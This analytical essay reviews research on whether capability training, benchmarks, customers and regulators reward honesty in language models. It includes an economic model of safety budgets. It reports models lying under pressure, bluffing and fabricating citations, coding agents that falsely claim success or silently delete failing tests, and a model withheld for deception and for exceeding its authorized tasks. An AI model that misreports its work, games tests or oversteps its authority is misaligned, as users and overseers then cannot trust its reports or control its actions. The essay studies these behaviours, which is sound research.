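Training that rewards only correct answers leaves models badly overconfident, as Damani and colleagues' calibration errors showed. Some overconfidence can also come from the arithmetic of the training method. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a cell. They used a proper scoring rule as the reward, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

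| Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 0.29 |
| GRPO without the division step | 68% | 0.04 |
| RLOO | 68% | 0.04 |
| PPO | 67% | 0.04 |

GRPO, a very common method, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division causes the problem.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half of the model's predictions say 0.7 while the other half say 0.9. When the event happens, 0.9 earns 0.25 points more than 0.7. When it doesn't, 0.9 earns 1.10 points less. On average, the advantage of saying 0.9 is:

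0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ −0.15

Training should therefore favor 0.7. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, 2 units, so the advantage becomes:

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8

Now training favors 0.9. The heavy penalty for being confidently wrong has shrunk to the size of the small bonus for being confidently right.

This experiment rewarded honest probabilities, so it didn't test capability training. It does show that a method developers chose for its results in math can undermine honesty training. Dropping the division step fixed the calibration without reducing accuracy, so models don't always have to be overconfident to be accurate.

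Other stages of training can also make models less honest. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction tuning and training on human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi doesn't claim to have found the cause. The trained models may just be more likely to follow an instruction to cite something. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrications would increase most on the questions where the temptation was greatest, and they didn't.

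### Admitting failure

A model that has just failed a task can say so, say nothing or claim success. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested what correctness-only training does to this choice. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, by example, to admit its failures. They then trained it on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on the solution. They repeated this second phase 20 times with different random seeds:

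| | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 34% | 49% |
| Failures admitted | 26% | 90% |

Before capability training, the model admitted 68% of its failures. Afterward, the average across runs was 63%, with ten runs above 68% and ten below. The average spillover is therefore slightly negative, but it predicts individual runs poorly. A laboratory that trained a single model might easily conclude that the training had made it much more candid or much less candid.

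In six runs with the same seed, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters the rounding. This small change was enough to make the share of failures admitted range from 19% to 85%.

The same instability appeared in a behavior unrelated to honesty. A model taught to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when did so anywhere from 0 to 90% of the time after further training. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. So admitting failure seems to drift because the reward doesn't depend on it, rather than because the reward penalizes it.

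Feng and colleagues reduced the drift with a penalty for moving away from the starting model's behavior on failed puzzles. With the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer puzzles, while the 7-billion-parameter models solved slightly more.

The instability is also a reason for caution about *AbstentionBench*. Each reasoning model it tests has one training history, and repeating the same procedure might have produced a model that abstained more.

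### When more skill protects honesty

In one experiment, making a model more skilled kept it honest. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave a small model lists of facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed. To report that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. They deliberately left a loophole by also rewarding the model for claiming, without proof, that the conclusion followed.

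When the conclusion doesn't follow, this claim is a bluff that always earns b points. An honest attempt earns r points if the list is valid, which happens with probability p. Honesty therefore pays better on average when:

p × r / b > 1

The researchers set r at 1.39 times b and trained two versions of the model, one of which had practiced the task first. Each row covers three runs:

| Starting model | p | p × r / b | Honest answers at the end |
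|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra practice | 0.66 | 0.92 | 20–47% |
| With extra practice | 0.77 | 1.07 | 78–82% |

Both versions of the model were about equally honest at the start. The extra practice made honest attempts succeed more often, which favored them over bluffing. It also made the model's answers more consistent on problems where the conclusion does follow, which the researchers think helped too.

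Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control experiment to separate the effect of skill from the effect of reward. In some runs, they rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate, so getting better earned no extra reward. They compared nine such runs with nine ordinary ones, all with p × r / b below 1 at the start. Every run with random rewards collapsed into bluffing, while five of the ordinary runs stayed honest or recovered.

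Skill helped here because answering honestly was itself a task, and doing it well was rewarded. Most self-reports, such as "I don't know" or "I deleted the tests", don't take more skill to write, and becoming more skilled doesn't earn the model more reward for them. The extra practice was also unusual because it rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, never bluffs. Laboratories can't often arrange this. A program, for example, can pass its tests and still be broken.

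### Comparisons across models

The MASK benchmark separates lying from being wrong by testing whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Ren and colleagues ranked 27 models by the computing power used to train them, then compared that ranking with the models' rankings for accuracy and honesty. The correlation with accuracy was 87%, where 100% would mean the rankings matched exactly. The correlation with honesty was −60%, so models trained with more computing power tended to lie more.

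Part of the negative correlation between scale and honesty on MASK may come from how the benchmark counts lies. MASK counts a false statement as a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. Larger models hold consistent beliefs more often, so they have more chances to lie. In a post about the work, Ren and colleagues said that other versions of the measure gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations. They were confident that honesty doesn't rise with scale, but not that it falls.

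Newer models do much better on MASK. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of lying among ten leading models, at 26.6%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Models became far more capable over the same period, but honesty hasn't improved steadily. It fell with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, then rose again with Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, as it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false.

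Some tests of honesty mostly measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this with 26 chat models from before mid-2024. They took the models' scores on 12 capability tests and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This single score captured 71% of the variation. They then compared each model's rank on it with its rank on various safety tests, with higher scores meaning safer behavior:

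| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 81% |
| Sycophancy (not echoing the user's opinion) | −67% |
| Calibration error | 20% |
| Brier score | 96% |

The correlations for the two calibration measures are with accuracy on the same questions. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA behaved like another capability test. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on honesty, which the paper calls safetywashing.

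The Brier score and calibration error give such different results because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 100% is overconfident, but its average penalty is only 0.10. The Brier score is therefore useful for comparing two ways of training the same model, but misleading for comparing the honesty of models with different accuracy.

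### Why a correlation doesn't show what training does

Even a good measure of honesty can't tell us, from a comparison of finished models, what another hour of capability training would do. Suppose every 100 hours of capability training lowers a model's honesty score by 5 points, and every 10 hours of honesty training raises it by 10. All models start at 70, and richer laboratories spend more on both:

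| Laboratory | Capability training | Honesty training | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 hours | 0 hours | 65 |
| B | 200 hours | 10 hours | 70 |
| C | 300 hours | 20 hours | 75 |

Capability and honesty have a perfect positive correlation across the models. But if laboratory A concludes from this that capability training improves honesty and adds 100 hours of it, its honesty score falls to 60 instead of rising to 70.

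The recent MASK scores could reflect something like this, since Anthropic trains its models for honesty as well as capability. The older negative correlation could mislead in the opposite direction, because MASK applies pressure through instructions and developers may have trained larger models harder to follow them. To measure spillover, researchers have to start from one model, change only the capability training and check whether its honesty changes, as Feng and colleagues did.

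### Ability and disposition

People who expect capability to bring honesty can point to evidence that stronger models know more about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) both review this work, including a 2022 study in which Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were fairly well calibrated about their own answers when the question had the right format. In other research, models predicted their own behavior better than other models could, even when those other models had trained on records of that behavior.

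The gains from size may level off, though. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) measured how well signals of a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored near chance and one with 7 billion scored 0.78, but one with 72 billion scored only 0.81. Models trained to reason at length did no better, scoring between 0.64 and 0.73.

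A model that knows more about itself also doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. *MIRROR* (2026) tested 16 models from eight laboratories and found that they had some idea of which subjects they were good at, but didn't use it well when deciding how to act. Larger models had the same problem. External restrictions worked better, cutting the rate of confident failures from 60% to 14%.

An honest report requires both the ability to tell what is true and the disposition to say it. Several experiments found the first without the second:

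- GPT-4o often admitted having lied on MASK once Ren and colleagues removed the pressure. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.
- Bottman and Oblomkov examined the internal activity of ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. A simple detector, fitted before the training, could still separate the conclusions that followed from those that didn't, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on the same scale from chance to perfect.
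- Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on an unanswerable question and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that such models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so.

Feng and colleagues' results fit this pattern less neatly. When they inserted a message telling the model that its attempt was wrong, it didn't admit the error any more consistently. Inserting the blank line that usually came before an admission did help. This suggests that missing evidence of failure wasn't the main obstacle to admissions in that experiment, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a silent model had recognized its error.

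Capability training seems to act mostly on a model's outputs. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that correctness-only training improves arithmetic by changing the model's final outputs and leaves its internal representation of errors largely unchanged. If so, this training may add little self-knowledge, and it can still make the model less likely to report the self-knowledge it has.

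Even if greater capability doesn't make a model honest by itself, it could still make honesty training more effective. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can only abstain at random, however strongly training rewards good abstentions. One that can tell them apart may need only a little training or prompting. Kirichenko and colleagues got both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more, with little loss of precision, by adding a prompt that described when to abstain. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also helps a model lie, since it has to know the truth to hide it deliberately.

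### Which direction has better support

There is better evidence that honesty training raises capability than that capability training raises honesty, though neither effect is large or dependable. In several experiments, training models to judge solutions improved their problem solving, while training them to solve problems improved their judgments much less. The best-controlled studies of capability training found losses or drift in models' abstention and admission of failure. The clearest gain came from a task in which researchers could check and reward the honest answer.

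Capability training reliably reduces one kind of false report. A coding agent that always claims success makes fewer false claims as it fails less often. Its users are better off, but it still admits none of its failures. The remaining bad fixes are also mixed in with more good ones.

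## Whether benchmarks, customers and regulators reward honesty

Honesty training that makes a model give fewer right answers can still be worthwhile if somebody rewards the honesty directly. Honesty might improve the model's leaderboard rank, bring in customers or keep its developer out of court. But people can only reward honesty they can see, and some kinds of self-report are much easier to check than others.

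### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers compare and advertise their models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing beats abstaining when answers are graded only as right or wrong. They also examined ten influential benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know."

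The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates responses to real user requests out of 10. Even there, admitting ignorance may earn only a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while an answer with factual errors can earn a 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues argue that extra tests for invented answers won't change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. To show why, they had four leading models answer the SimpleQA questions using a simple method to reduce errors. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and said "I don't know" if they disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

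They propose an open rubric, which means stating in the question how the test scores errors and abstentions. For example, under a rubric that gives abstaining 75% of the credit for a right answer, the threshold rule implies that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If errors carry no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess.

The table shows how the error-reducing method changed each model's score, in points out of 100:

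| Model | Scoring not stated (accuracy) | Told to guess (accuracy) | Told of a 1-point error penalty (net score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −10 | +2 | +9 |
| GPT-5 | −7 | +1 | +12 |
| Grok 4 | −13 | +2 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −3 | +1 | +3 |

In the middle column, the model had to guess and couldn't abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers, which produced the small gains. The last column tests abstention, and there the method helped all four models.

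Stating the scoring rules can also change which model is more accurate. With no instructions about scoring, o4-mini again had higher accuracy than the more cautious GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. When the question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy without instructions came from caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

Models don't yet follow stated rules very well. The four leading models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Mohamadi and colleagues, described earlier, saw even less response to a stated penalty.

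Developers could train models to follow the scoring rules stated in a question better, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model could therefore learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing otherwise.

### A leaderboard where wrong answers cost points

AA-Omniscience, a widely followed leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, already penalizes errors (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer counts as zero. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

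Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. This guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. In late October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's slightly older Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

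These figures let us work out how the size of the penalty affects the ranking. Carbon got 58% of the questions right and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, so about 4.6% of its answers were wrong. Argon got 48% right. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which with its guess rate implies that it got about 65% right. Out of 100 questions:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
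| Right | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong | 17.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Declined | 17.7 | 37.4 | 49.9 |
| Score, no penalty | **65** | 58 | 48 |
| Score, 1 point per error | 48 | **53** | 46 |
| Score, 3 points per error | 13 | **44** | 42 |
| Score, 9 points per error | −91 | 17 | **29** |

Each of the three models scores highest at some penalty. Carbon overtakes Opus 5.5 once the penalty per error reaches about 0.6 points, and Argon overtakes Carbon at about 4 points. The models might have declined more often if they had been told about the larger penalties, so the last two rows only illustrate the arithmetic.

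The firm also includes the guess rate in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and not guessing for another 5%. By those weights, a model that cut its guess rate from 59% to 11% without losing any right answers would gain 2.4 points.

Carbon took first place in October with 59 points, one more than Opus 5.5. Compared with Opus 5.5, it gained about 2 points from its lower guess rate and lost about 0.7 from its lower accuracy. If the whole 15% had gone to accuracy, Opus 5.5 would probably have come first.

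GPT-6.2 Astra placed second in the index in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, despite its high guess rate. A laboratory can make up a couple of points lost to guessing elsewhere, for example by improving its model's coding or scientific work.

Models have improved a lot on the test in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above zero. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a later ranking in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with just 13 points. It answered 54% of the questions correctly and guessed on 88% of the rest.

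Google then released a model that was less accurate but guessed far less. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that, on the original version of the test, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, 5 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and had a guess rate of 15%. Its net score was 42, compared with 33 for the earlier model. A test that measured only accuracy would have scored Argon lower than its predecessor. We can't tell whether the leaderboard influenced Google, which may have had other reasons to want a model that guesses less.

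The guess rate would be a bad target by itself because a model that always declines to answer gets a perfect score, as on the honesty measures discussed earlier. In one of its rankings, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### A test of consistency

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of how reliably models answer easy prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the 544 prompts, which are arranged in families of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. To pass a family, a model has to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants.

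The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but passed only 86% of the families on average. Rare, independent mistakes would explain much of that gap. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time.

The test rewards a model for catching its own mistakes before it answers, but not for admitting that it can't answer. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, passing just over 92% of the families. The same model guesses on 59% of the factual questions it can't answer correctly, so a model can evidently be dependable on easy questions without admitting ignorance on hard ones.

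### Whether users want confident answers

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (The Conversation, September 2025) that users would soon leave ChatGPT for something else if it admitted "I don't know" in response to even 30% of queries. Xing also argued that estimating uncertainty takes more computation, which would be expensive for a service that handles millions of queries a day. That expense seems easier to justify in areas such as finance and medicine, where a wrong answer can cost far more.

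Both points have good replies. On computation, OpenAI had already argued that knowing one's limits can take much less of it than being accurate. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori. The error-reducing method that Kalai and colleagues tested does support Xing's point, because it needs two answers and a comparison instead of one answer. But a model trained to abstain, like those described earlier, can write "I don't know" in a single response.

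How often a model abstains depends on the questions. Argon declines about half of the AA-Omniscience questions, but those are meant to be hard. Many everyday requests, such as drafting an email, have no right answer that the model could fail to know. A developer can also set a low confidence threshold for answering in a consumer product, or have the model offer a guess and label it as one.

Experiments with people suggest that Xing is partly right about what users like. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but their own answers were more accurate.

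This bias can affect training as well as sales. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the human ratings that developers use to train models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A laboratory that pays for such ratings and trains on them may make its model overconfident.

Even a slight preference for confidence could matter in public rankings based on users' votes. On one of these, Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the March 2026 ratings of the top four companies, which ranged from 1,481 for OpenAI to 1,503 for Anthropic. The ratings work like those in chess, so the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is:

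1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 53%

If honest hedging lost Anthropic's model just 3 of every 100 such votes, its lead over OpenAI's would disappear.

Users do object to some bad behavior, though. As described earlier, they were much more likely to express dissatisfaction in sessions where a coding agent made a false claim about its work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its high intelligence. It complains that the model often misjudges what the user wants and works toward whatever an AI grader would score highly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to unhappy customers by saying that the company would prioritize making its next models nicer to work with. However, a model can become nicer to work with without becoming more honest.

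### Whether businesses pay for fewer errors

Some businesses have an obvious reason to pay for honesty. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The article's headline figure, however, conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis published for Carbon.

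Suppose a correct citation saves a lawyer $50 of work and an invented one costs $500 on average, given that lawyers catch most of them. Each error then costs ten times what a right answer is worth, so a law firm should want a model that declines to answer rather than invent a citation. With these figures, Argon is the best of the three models in the table above, even though it gives the fewest right answers.

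Technology journalists treat a low guess rate as news. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) points out that Carbon hallucinates more than Argon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads instead with professional work, coding, computer use and lower cost.

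Cost may well matter more to buyers than honesty. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, reports a significant drop in the model's hallucinations but judges that an 83% price rise and cybersecurity worries overshadowed its strengths.

Prices don't show a clear premium for guessing less. At standard prices in October, Carbon cost $7.76 per task on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.25 and Opus 5.5 cost $10.04, and both guessed on 50% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. Prices reflect many things besides honesty, and Google at first offered Carbon only to selected cybersecurity teams, so most businesses hadn't been able to choose it. A company could provide better evidence by selling two versions of the same model, one of which guessed less, and publishing how many customers paid extra for that version.

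### Courts and regulators

The law mostly addresses honesty indirectly. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

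A model that abstained more often when uncertain might give less dangerous medical advice, so these suits could give OpenAI some reason to train for abstention. But they mainly target what the company said about its product. OpenAI could reduce its legal risk by changing its marketing, adding warnings or restricting the topics ChatGPT discusses, none of which would make the model's self-reports more accurate.

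The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. In this law too, deception means a company deceiving its customers.

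If a company advertises that its coding agent reports its work accurately, but its own logs show that the agent often falsely claims success, the agent's dishonesty becomes evidence against the company. The company then has a reason to fix the agent, stop advertising its accuracy, or keep less thorough records. A cautious lawyer might even see risk in training a model to confess, because every confession is a written account of something that went wrong, and an investigator could ask to see it.

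### A release withheld after alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

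This is the clearest case of a laboratory giving up something valuable over honesty. OpenAI's next top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't come out until November 17, and in the meantime Google took first place on the Intelligence Index. A rule that blocks deceptive models also gives product teams a reason to care about honesty training, because without that training they may have no model to sell.

It is harder to say how much of the decision was about honesty. A model that exceeds its authority has a separate fault, which can cause expensive accidents even if the model reports them truthfully. OpenAI also set the standard itself and can change it. A company under more financial pressure, or further behind its rivals, might decide differently about a similar model.

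The decision also didn't make OpenAI's models more honest in every respect. GPT-6 Astra guessed on 50% of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which did pass the company's review, guessed on 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception," so the company does look at particular kinds of dishonesty before a release, but a model can improve on those and still bluff more about facts.

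### What each of them can observe

The incentives differ partly because people see different things:

| | "I don't know" and stated confidence | Verdicts on its own work | Admissions of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Yes, if they score them | Yes, if the right answer is known | Only in tests built to provoke misconduct |
| Customers | Yes, but rarely whether they were justified | When the work later fails | Rarely, unless they read the logs |
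| Courts and regulators | In chat records, usually after harm | After harm | In company records, if they ask for them |
| The developer's release tests | Yes | Yes | When a test provokes misconduct and the logs record it |

A customer sees an abstention right away but never sees the wrong answer it prevented, so the benefit of honesty is easier to miss than the drawback. A large company could measure that benefit by checking a sample of the thousands of answers it receives, much as a benchmark does, but someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day can't.

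Admissions of misconduct are even harder to reward. Suppose two coding agents each delete three failing tests, and only one says so. To a customer who doesn't read the logs, the silent agent seems to have done the better job. The software might break months later, but by then the customer may find it hard to trace the fault to the deleted tests. Only someone who checked both agents' records at the time would know which to prefer, and hardly anyone outside the laboratory has the access and time to do that.

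## What a capability gain does to a laboratory's safety budget

Benchmarks and customers give a laboratory some reason to train models that know when they might be wrong, but very little reason to train models that admit misconduct. The laboratory also wants capable models for its own sake. If honesty training makes models more capable, perhaps the laboratory will pay for it without any help from its safety team. The argument goes like this:

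1. Honesty training raises capability.
2. Laboratories fund what raises capability.
3. Laboratories will therefore fund honesty training.
4. The honesty they fund this way covers the honesty that safety needs.
5. The safety budget can therefore shrink.

### Who argues for a negative alignment tax

People at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, defend the early steps of the argument in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. They think nobody can realistically stop the commercial pressure to build more powerful AI. Under that pressure, a safety technique is more likely to spread if it also makes models more capable, because even a laboratory that cares only about profit must then adopt it to keep up.

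The paper's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that produced InstructGPT. The paper notes that RLHF made leading models both less toxic and more useful, and that the top laboratories all adopted it, probably to stay competitive rather than out of concern about catastrophe.

Some commenters thought the example proved less than it seemed to. RLHF teaches a model to answer requests, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, but it also teaches the model to refuse some requests, which makes it slightly less useful. A large gain in usefulness from learning to answer could hide a small loss from learning to refuse.

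AE Studio also surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers who had received grants. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with some probability of advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing alignment and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. A commenter noted that both statements are extreme, since "some probability" could be tiny. Someone could reject both and still expect most alignment work to carry a tax.

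AE Studio has kept making its case in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which lists research it presents as good for both safety and usefulness. The list includes training models to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which reduces the alignment tax but doesn't make it negative. AE Studio's chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt, has suggested that an agent built to value other agents' goals might gain social skills that depend on valuing them. That is a hypothesis about future designs, and the original post calls the whole idea fairly speculative.

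None of this implies that safety budgets can shrink. The post says that some decisions would still trade performance against alignment, and that presenting capability gains as safety progress is a real concern. The last two steps of the argument therefore need separate support.

### Testing the premises

Whether honesty training raises capability depends on the kind of self-report:

| Training | Effect on right answers | Who might pay for it anyway |
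|---|---|---|
| Stating calibrated confidence | Usually a slight loss in math, mixed elsewhere | Customers who need probabilities |
| Saying "I don't know" | Usually a loss compared with correctness-only training | Customers for whom errors are expensive |
| Judging its own answers | Often a gain of about a point, more in one larger model | Almost any product team |
| Admitting misconduct | No gain shown, and a serious loss with one method | Hardly anyone outside the safety team |

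OpenAI's experiment with fifteen good traits produced larger gains than most, but it supports funding the whole package more than it supports funding honesty.

A laboratory with limited computing power funds whatever raises capability most per unit of compute, so it may pass over honesty training even when that training also raises capability.

The laboratory also has to notice the gain. The benefit of RLHF was obvious to anyone who compared the answers. A 1-point gain from judging answers is much harder to detect, and a laboratory that tries the method once could easily get an unlucky run and drop it.

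The next premise, that self-interested spending covers all the honesty that safety requires, is the weakest. Product teams can adopt the useful part of a technique and leave the rest. The commenter who doubted that a tax can fall below zero gave the example of an agent that considers an action's consequences before taking it. A developer can have it check whether the action is ethical, whether it will work, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer, so a developer who wanted only performance would leave out the ethics.

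The same could be true of a coding agent. Checking whether its repairs work helps it complete more of them, but telling the user when it has broken its instructions doesn't.

Even if all the premises held, the budget might not shrink. A safety team also works on security, misuse and monitoring, and it could move any money it saved on honesty to those areas.

### A model of the budget

A small economic model shows how much a laboratory would buy by itself. Let x be the amount of honesty training, in arbitrary units. The private marginal benefit, which is what the laboratory gains from a little more training through better products, is:

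10 − 2x

The first units bring the laboratory the most, and later ones bring less. Each unit costs 4 and also brings a safety benefit of 4 through avoided accidents and easier supervision. That benefit goes to other people and doesn't show up in the laboratory's revenue.

The laboratory stops buying when its private benefit falls to the cost:

10 − 2x = 4, so x = 3

The best amount counts the safety benefit too:

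10 − 2x + 4 = 4, so x = 5

The table shows the same result one unit at a time. Each private return is the average of 10 − 2x over that unit:

| Unit | Cost | Private return | Safety benefit | Net gain to the laboratory | Net gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | +5 | +9 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | +3 | +7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 | +5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | +3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −3 | +1 |
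| 6 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −5 | −1 |

The fourth and fifth units cost 8 and return 4 to the laboratory, so the safety budget must supply the other 4, which buys 8 worth of safety.

How much the capability gain saves depends on whether safety needs a fixed amount of honesty. Suppose the safety team has decided that it needs 5 units, whatever they cost. If the training did nothing for the product, the team would pay the full cost of 20. With the private returns in the table, it pays only 4. The funding argument is mostly right in this case, since the capability gain covers four-fifths of the cost.

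But suppose there is no fixed target, and someone invents a better method that raises the private marginal benefit to 12 − 2x. The laboratory now buys 4 units on its own, and the best amount rises to 6, because each unit is worth more than before. The models end up more honest and more capable, but the last two units still cost 8 and return only 4 to the laboratory, so the safety budget still has to supply the other 4.

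These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory wouldn't know its curves this precisely. The figure of 4 also assumes that the product team contributes the other 4, which is the full value of what it gets back. If the safety team pays the full 8, half of its money subsidizes the product.

### Adding candour about misconduct

Candour about misconduct has no private return in this model, since a customer who doesn't read the logs can't tell the candid agent from the silent one. Suppose safety needs 2 units of it, at the same cost of 4 each:

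| | Cost | Paid by the product budget | Paid by the safety budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 units of ordinary honesty training | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Next 2 units | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 units of candour training | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 16 | 12 |

The product budget pays for more than half of the honesty training, but none of that money goes to training candour. A laboratory's managers could easily conclude that honesty training was paying for itself if they looked only at the total.

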